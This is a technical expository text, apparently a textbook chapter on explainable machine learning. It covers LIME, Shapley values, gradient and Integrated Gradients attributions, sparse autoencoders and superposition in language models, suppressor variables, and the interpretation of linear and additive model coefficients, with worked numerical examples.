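The main difficulty is deciding what counts as near. For the accepted applicant with the late payment, an explanation can use all eight profiles as the altered copies and leave out the penalty. If every profile has the same weight, the late payment is the most important feature, because keeping it has a coefficient of +0.75 for refusal, while keeping low debt and keeping long employment each have −0.25. If each changed fact instead divides a profile's weight by four, the coefficients become +0.36 for the late payment and −0.64 for each of the other two, which makes the late payment the least important feature.

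A reader can check how closely g matches the model on the case being explained. The lender accepts this applicant, so the correct output is 0. The equal-weight fit gives 0.50 and the narrower one gives 0.10. The narrower fit is more faithful here but less informative about applicants who differ from this one in several ways.

LIME and Shapley values are closely related, since a linear fit can produce Shapley values exactly, as Enouen and Liu describe. The fit must use v(S) for each set of features and weight a set of s of the n features in proportion to 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. SHAP's KernelSHAP algorithm uses this result. The weights are largest for sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features, whereas LIME gives most weight to copies that keep nearly all the features.

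### Gradient methods

If the model is a neural network and its internals are accessible, derivatives are a faster option. The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, ∂f/∂xⱼ, at the case in question. A single backward pass gives all the derivatives. Each one measures how quickly the output would change if that feature changed slightly. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

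The method needs an output that changes smoothly. The derivatives of the lender's score are its coefficients, 2, 1 and −1, but the decision to accept or refuse is flat except at the threshold, so its gradient is almost always 0. Smooth models can have flat regions too. Suppose a fraud detector's risk score rises by 0.1 with each failed login until it reaches 1 at ten failures. For an account with twenty failures, the gradient is 0, even though the failed logins alone caused the high score.

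Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the account with twenty failed logins and a baseline of none, the derivative is 0.1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 to the failed logins as a whole, which is the entire difference between the two risk scores. The gradient of 0 at twenty failed logins is also correct, because one more or one fewer would not change the score.

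### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. In interviews, 84 per cent of participants said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled approach that practitioners used to resolve them. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline, since a feature that matters under one baseline may not matter under another.

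*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output using the same features, and then comparing their value functions and baselines. The first check matters even in the lender example, where the late payment ranks first by magnitude for the score but last for the decision. With all eight profiles as background, the Shapley values for the score are +1 for the late payment and −1/2 for each of the other two facts. For the decision, they are +5/24 for the late payment and −7/24 for each of the others.

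Feature rankings can also disagree when two features carry nearly the same information, because one trained model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. Rankings faithful to each model must then differ, but a stable ranking must stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this conflict to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A method can leave the two features unranked, which gives up completeness, or it can give up faithfulness or stability.

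### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even with an agreed method and baseline, an attribution may not answer the reader's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine questions about what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant. They prove a result about methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

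The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

Suppose two models use only income, and the baseline income is $30,000. Both give an approval score of 0.4 at the baseline and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $50,000. A complete and linear method must give income a share of +0.2 in both. But the first model's score is still rising at $50,000, while the second's peaks at $45,000 and is falling by $50,000. A higher income would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, and the attribution cannot show which model the lender has. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for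 any two local behaviours and any value of the attribution.

They state the consequence in terms of a test that tries to tell the two kinds of model apart from the attribution alone:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all models of the second kind. If a test is right at least 90 per cent of the time for every rising model, it cannot guarantee more than 10 per cent for the falling ones. A coin flip guarantees 50 per cent for both, so it does equally well when the two guarantees are added together.

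The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so attributions for a particular trained network might still be informative. It does not apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient when the question concerns a small enough change. To test for the problem in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

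These errors could affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit. The theorem shows this inference is unsafe without further assumptions about the model.

Enouen and Liu prove that observational Shapley values, taken for all inputs together rather than for one case, can answer every question about a class of models only if the models contain no interactions between features. As a check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset. On a bird classification task, they found a large gap in accuracy between the two models. The check should use the same output as the attribution, because an additive model matches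 the lender's score perfectly, while the attributions for the lender's decisions still include the effects of interactions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. The applicant with the late payment might ask which single change would have led to a refusal. Running the model three times, with one feature changed each time, shows that either high debt or short employment would have done so, but clearing the late payment would not. Questions about many features changing together need far more runs, and someone still has to decide which combinations are realistic.

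## Features a neural network learns for itself

Attributions to pixels or tokens don't describe what a network computes between its input and its output. A language model that continues an Arabic sentence must detect that the text is Arabic, although its inputs are only tokens, with no label for the language. Researchers look for such learned features in the network's activations, and single neurons are the obvious place to start.

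A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves, but many are not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One member of the team scored a sample of that model's neurons without knowing which items were neurons, and he could not form a hypothesis about what the median neuron represented.

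Training can favour such mixtures. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of 3/4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to get readable neurons by training networks in which very few are active at once, but they gave up on the idea partly because of this calculation.

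### Three features in two dimensions

A second cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this. In this account, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a direction usually involves many neurons.

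Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). It can give them the directions

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Elhage and colleagues consider this the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features. The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction (it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results) and then applies ReLU.

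| Features present | Activation | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two values of −0.5 in the first row are interference, which occurs because the directions are not perpendicular. ReLU removes it when only one feature is present, so the network recovers that feature perfectly. When two features are present, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are present they cancel completely. The first neuron's value is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, where the x's are the features, so that neuron depends on all three.

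The triangle is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Giving one neuron to each of two features and always treating the third as absent would produce an error of 0.05. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.50.

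ReLU can't remove positive interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes as the harmful kind because it makes absent features look present. Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, and each gives its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained cancelled such readings by subtracting a constant before the ReLU and lengthening the directions to compensate. Larger layers have room for many more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

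### Sparse autoencoders

The directions were known in the example, but for a real network researchers have only the activations and must infer directions that could have produced them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues.

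An encoder first calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is active:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f's to 0. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations, a method known as TopK.

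The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and analysed one with 4,096 features most closely.

A transcoder is similar in design to an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input, using a few active features at a time. It therefore approximates a step of the network's computation, rather than describing the activations at one point as an autoencoder does.

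### Labelling a feature

Training produces directions without names, so a researcher works out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. Because a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, language models now write most of the labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model received only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the proportion of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

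Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a feature's label fit its effects. Given only the label, Claude had to pick the tokens that the feature made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for dictionary features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A good label may describe only a feature's strong activations. One feature found by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. When the feature is strongly active, 98 per cent of the tokens are Arabic, but when it is barely active, only 25 per cent are. A label written from the strongest examples would not reflect this difference.

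The texts that activate a feature also can't show what prevents it from activating. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues give an example in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025): a feature that promotes "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", but not if the city is Montreal. The texts that activate it would suggest a label such as "languages of Canadian cities" and wouldn't reveal the exception. They found such exceptions for over a quarter of the features they examined in GPT-2 small, and propose describing features by rules instead.

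### Ablation and steering

A feature might reflect a pattern in the text that the network never uses. To test this for the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues removed its contribution from the activations and let the rest of the network run as usual. In an example text, the network became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and slightly better at predicting a full stop. When they instead held the feature at its highest observed value and gave the network the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the network continued in Arabic instead of counting.

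This is good evidence because the autoencoder learned only from the layer's activations, not from their effect on the output. Nothing in its training would make a direction that is active on Arabic text also make the model produce Arabic text. However, Bricken and colleagues chose their most detailed examples because they were easy to analyse, and the tests provide little information about how complete or natural the rest of the dictionary is.

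### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary has three, one of which responds to single digits within base64 text. Another dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. This division into narrower features is called feature splitting. Each narrower feature may be perfectly accurate, but the number of base64 features attributed to the network depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

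Sometimes a general feature stays off in cases that a more specific feature covers, which researchers call feature absorption. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents a dog as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for "dog". A dictionary with exactly those directions needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary's "dog" direction includes the animal part, a single activation of √2 gives the same vector, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then stays off for dogs, and a reader who relied on it to find every mention of an animal would miss the dogs.

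In a random sample of texts, the Arabic feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active each time. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has not detected the property in the feature's label.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which affect the features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

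In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The average is much higher than in Paulo and Belrose's result, possibly because the model and dictionary were smaller.

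The unstable features matter less to the network. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the network's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Their labels were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones.

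The unstable directions were more reproducible as a group than individually. In every run they filled roughly the same part of the activation space, but each autoencoder divided that part up differently. This partly supports the method, because a reader can trust that the network represents something in that region, but there is no reason to treat one run's directions as the real features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that recurred across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary.

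### Reconstruction error and missing features

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and what it leaves out may matter. Bricken and colleagues measured the loss by replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction and checking how well the network still predicted text. A dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's benefit to prediction, and one of 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. They warn that the remainder probably contains many rare features, so explaining each further percentage point may take more features than the last.

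Even an accurate reconstruction may use the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, for which they knew the true directions. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version of the test, some directions appeared much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of which were the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

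When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200, though its reconstruction would still have looked respectable. So the failure isn't inevitable, but reconstruction accuracy alone is not enough to detect it. The artificial directions were also independent of each other, unlike the features of real text.

### Features in random networks

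To check that their features reflected what the transformer had learned, Bricken and colleagues shuffled its weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled version. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers found them hard to interpret. They concluded that training had given the original transformer a richer structure than the data alone would produce.

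Automatic labelling may fail to distinguish features found in a trained network from those found in a random one. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that dictionaries trained on randomly initialised transformers can still receive plausible automatic labels. This can happen because a random network still turns different tokens into different vectors, and a feature that responds to one token is easy to label.

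Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, but kept some of the autoencoders' weights at or near their random starting values. In one version, the directions could move only a limited distance from those values. Its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It also matched or beat the ordinary autoencoder on a test of causal editing, which checks whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still give the city's language as French.

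The limit in that version still left the directions considerable room to change. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with a new, learned direction perpendicular to the first. Learning the directions does help. When they could not move at all, the score for causal editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders, and for one type of autoencoder the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But on a test of how well single features identify known concepts, such as the topic of a news story, completely random directions matched the learned ones at 0.70, because with more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

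Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. This seems fair, because a high label score shows that someone can predict when a feature is active but doesn't show that the network uses the feature as a unit.

### Probes and prompts

A researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe, which is simpler than building a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns from labelled examples to detect a chosen property in the activations. For example, a probe trained on Arabic and other texts can test whether a network represents Arabic. Prompting is simpler than steering, since a user who wants an answer in Arabic can usually ask for it. Conmy and Nanda's anger feature outperformed an earlier steering technique, but that result does not show how the feature compares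 with a well-written prompt.

Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks or failed to generalise from one task to another. These results weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders to detect or control something already known. They matter less for discovery, because a probe can only find properties that someone thought to label, and a sparse autoencoder can suggest others. A researcher can then test those suggestions with a probe or an ablation.

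### Directions defined by their effect on words

A sparse autoencoder learns which directions make up the activations, without regard to what they do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect instead. They work with the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. For each layer they calculate

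J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the vector at that layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer, for the same or a later token. The average covers 1,000 texts. The model already has a fixed matrix that converts the last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying that matrix by J gives one direction per token, which shows how the earlier vector tends to affect the model's chances of producing that token, now or later. Each direction therefore has a label from the start, and nobody has to guess one from examples.

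They tested these directions mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then measured how much of a concept's representation these directions contain. They recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into two parts. The first was the best approximation using 16 of the word directions, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the second was the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange experiment with each. The first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared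 with 5 per cent for the second. When the researchers also stopped the second part from influencing the word directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method should have some advantage in a naming task, since it selects directions for their effect on words. The small contribution of the other 93 per cent is more surprising. It is also a reason for caution about judging an autoencoder by the variance it explains, because a small part of an activation can have most of the effect on a particular behaviour.

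The remaining part also contributes to the model's output. When the researchers suppressed the word directions, the model could still write fluently, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another test, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next and supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the strongest word directions only when the researchers asked it to name the part of speech. The model was evidently using the property both times, so a reader who saw only the word directions would have missed it in the first case. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

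### From features to the weights that compute them

All these methods describe what a network represents, but not how it computes it. The Arabic feature could have the same activation whether the network recognised the characters in the current token or attention carried the information over from earlier words. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that finding a feature does not directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it.

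A transcoder is trained to imitate a layer of the network. Its encoder shows what in the layer's input activates a feature, and its decoder shows what the feature adds to the output. But because it has its own weights, it may compute the same output in a different way than the layer does. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by dividing the network's own weight matrices into simpler pieces.

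## Coefficients of linear models and curves of additive models

A linear model needs no decomposition, because each of its parameters already belongs to one named feature. A feature's coefficient is the change in the output when that feature rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. Suppose a model predicts monthly rent in dollars as

rent = 400 + 15 × area − 40 × rooms

with the area in square metres. If two flats have the same number of rooms and one is a square metre larger, the model predicts $15 more for the larger one. If two flats have the same area and one has an extra room, the model predicts $40 less for it, perhaps because its rooms are smaller. This does not mean that the model predicts lower rents for flats with more rooms in general, since they usually have more space as well. If the extra room comes with another 12 square metres, the predicted rent rises by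 15 × 12 − 40 = $140.

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its feature, as in the earlier example of standardised income, so ranking features by their coefficients makes sense only if their units are comparable.

### Coefficients and odds

Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum to predict a probability p, but the sum equals the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₘxₘ

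The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Raising feature j by one unit adds θⱼ to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by e^θⱼ. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, one of −0.69 halves them, and one of 0 leaves them unchanged.

The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 10 per cent to 18 per cent, one of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, and one of 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Reading "twice the odds" as "twice the risk" is therefore nearly right for rare events but greatly overstates the increase for common ones.

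### How other features change a coefficient

A coefficient can change sign when a developer adds or removes another feature. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

For example, suppose that 30 per cent of frail people catch flu without a vaccine and 25 per cent with one, while the figures for everyone else are 10 and 5 per cent. Frail people make up 80 per cent of the vaccinated and 20 per cent of the unvaccinated. Then 21 per cent of vaccinated people catch flu (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5), compared with 14 per cent of the unvaccinated (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10). In a linear model with vaccination as its only feature, the coefficient on vaccination is +7 percentage points. If the model also includes frailty, that coefficient is −5 points.

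Both coefficients are correct, but they describe different comparisons. The +7 compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people in general, and the −5 compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people who are equally frail. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated needs the −5, though even that could be misleading if the groups also differ in some way the model leaves out.

When two features carry the same information, the data cannot determine their coefficients. If a model receives height in both centimetres and inches, coefficients of 1 and 0 produce the same predictions as 0 and 2.54, or as 3 and −5.08. If the features are only nearly identical, one set of coefficients fits best, but small changes in the training data can alter it greatly.

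### Suppressor variables

A feature can have a large coefficient even though it has no statistical link to the target. Let s be the signal that a model should predict and d a disturbance, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this case to introduce the problem. The best coefficients are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. But x₂ contains only the disturbance, so it is useless for predicting s on its own. It helps because subtracting it removes the disturbance from x₁. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has an average squared error of 0.5, and adding x₂ reduces the error to 0. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

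Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can detect the disease better by adjusting for the patient's age, and age then has a non-zero coefficient.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression in causal terms. Both s and d influence x₁, so x₁ is a collider. Looking only at cases with the same value of a collider creates a link between its causes. Among cases with x₁ = 2, for example, a higher d always comes with a lower s. The coefficient of −1 describes this relationship, which does not exist in the full data.

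### From coefficients to patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed converting the coefficients w into a pattern a:

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σ is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances, and ŝ is the model's output. In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, their covariance is 1, and the output has variance 1. So

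a₁ = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 1

a₂ = (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

and the pattern is (1, 0). Each entry shows how much a feature rises on average when the output rises by one. On average x₁ rises by one as well, and x₂ does not change.

The coefficients show how the model extracts the signal from the features, while the pattern shows which features contain the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues illustrate the difference with two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, so the pattern is more useful. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs to extract the signal as accurately as possible, which depends on the coefficients.

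Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, trained 40 linear classifiers to turn one woman's brain activity into sound, though not yet into intelligible speech. They then converted the coefficients to patterns, found the strongest values in frontal areas, and concluded that the decoder relied mainly on frontal activity. Strictly, that conclusion should rest on the coefficients, because the patterns show where the decoded signal appears rather than what the decoder relies on. Most of the electrodes were also in the frontal and lateral parts of the left hemisphere, so the data contained less information about other areas.

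### Why the coefficients are still true

The model uses x₂ even though the pattern's value for it is 0, so the coefficients (1, −1) describe the model's arithmetic correctly and the pattern (1, 0) does not. Setting the coefficient of x₂ to 0 changes the output to s + d and raises the average squared error from 0 to 1. A model trained without x₂ would have an error of only 0.5, because it would have learned to halve x₁.

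The pattern depends on the data as well as the model. If x₁ and x₂ were independent and each had variance 1, the same coefficients of (1, −1) would give a pattern of (0.5, −0.5). Coefficients that cancel noise in one dataset can combine separate pieces of evidence in another. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model's behaviour properly requires knowing how its features are related.

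They also make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the example, the output equals s, so across the data it is unrelated to x₂. Whether changing a feature changes the output depends on what else changes with it. Suppose the blood-pressure model corrects for age perfectly. If a clerk enters the wrong age, the prediction changes because the recorded blood pressure stays the same. If the patient grows older, blood pressure rises too, and the two effects on the prediction cancel.

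Haufe, Wilming and colleagues want attribution methods to give a non-zero score only to features statistically associated with the target, because people use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, make discoveries and choose what to change in the world. A doctor who sees that age was important to a prediction may conclude that age is linked to the disease. A high score for a protected attribute such as sex could mean that the model is only using it to remove sex differences from another measurement.

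This requirement is sensible for claims about the disease, but not for claims about the model. A score of 0 for age would wrongly suggest that the hospital could stop recording ages without making the predictions worse. The requirement also applies to one feature at a time, so it can rule out features that matter only in combination. For example, if a target is 1 exactly when two random yes/no features differ, each feature is independent of the target, although together they determine it.

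*Feature salience* (2026) raises a related problem with finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the target in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. An attribution method may highlight a watermark because the model relies on it as a shortcut or because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation, and the attribution alone cannot show which. In the second case, performance need not drop on images without watermarks.

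### Suppressors in attribution methods

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods can all credit suppressors because they describe how the output depends on the features. Suppose s = 0 and d = 1, so both features are 1 and the output is 0. With the average case as background, the interventional Shapley values are +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The observational version, which accounts for how the features are related, reduces these to +1/4 and −1/4 but still credits the suppressor.

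Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact results for a similar problem with two classes. Only x₁ depends on the class, but both features contain noise, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. For the best classifier,

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

The suppressor x₂ thus has a coefficient of 0 if the noise is uncorrelated, but it can have a larger coefficient than x₁ if x₁ is much noisier. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, also gives x₂ a non-zero score whenever c is not 0, while the pattern gives it 0.

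Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested more methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The class affected the upper left and lower left of each image. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so the upper right could only help a classifier remove noise. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each method separated class-related pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, the pattern scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. SHAP did moderately well. Some methods gave the upper right more importance than the lower left, where the class signal was free of the disturbance.

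The pattern's success is unsurprising because the test defines importance as association with the class, which is what the pattern estimates in linear data. The experiment is good evidence that the other methods don't reveal which features are associated with the class, but not that they describe the classifiers wrongly.

### Local patterns for nonlinear models

The original correction applies to linear models. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to others with a method called PatternLocal, which works in three steps:

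1. Fit a linear model around the case of interest, using LIME or a similar method.
2. Apply this linear model to real training examples, giving more weight to those near the case.
3. For each feature, calculate its weighted covariance with the linear model's output ỹ and divide by the output's variance plus a small constant λ:

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The method uses the model's output ỹ rather than the true label, because an explanation based on the label would describe the task and not the model.

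One of their examples has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A perfect classifier can use the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its derivatives with respect to the three features are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, so a gradient explanation usually assigns importance to the suppressor x₃. But the covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is proportional to s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂), which is always 0. In their simulation, PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance.

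That calculation uses the features' covariances in the whole population, which can differ from those in a neighbourhood. In a very small round neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so PatternLocal gives nearly the same relative importances as the linear model and again assigns importance to the suppressor. A large neighbourhood avoids this but makes the explanation less local.

On test images containing simple shapes, PatternLocal usually located the relevant pixels better than the other methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, two edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters do not use the model, so a method can score well on this test without explaining the model. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which users would rarely have. Users would also need enough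 training data near each case.

### Additive models

A linear model assumes that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect, which is often untrue. Blood pressure, for example, can be dangerous when it is either too low or too high. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Each fⱼ is a shape function, which turns one feature's value into a contribution to the output. The output can be a quantity such as rent or, as in logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds. Guidotti and colleagues compare these models to lenders' scorecards, in which each answer is worth a number of points.

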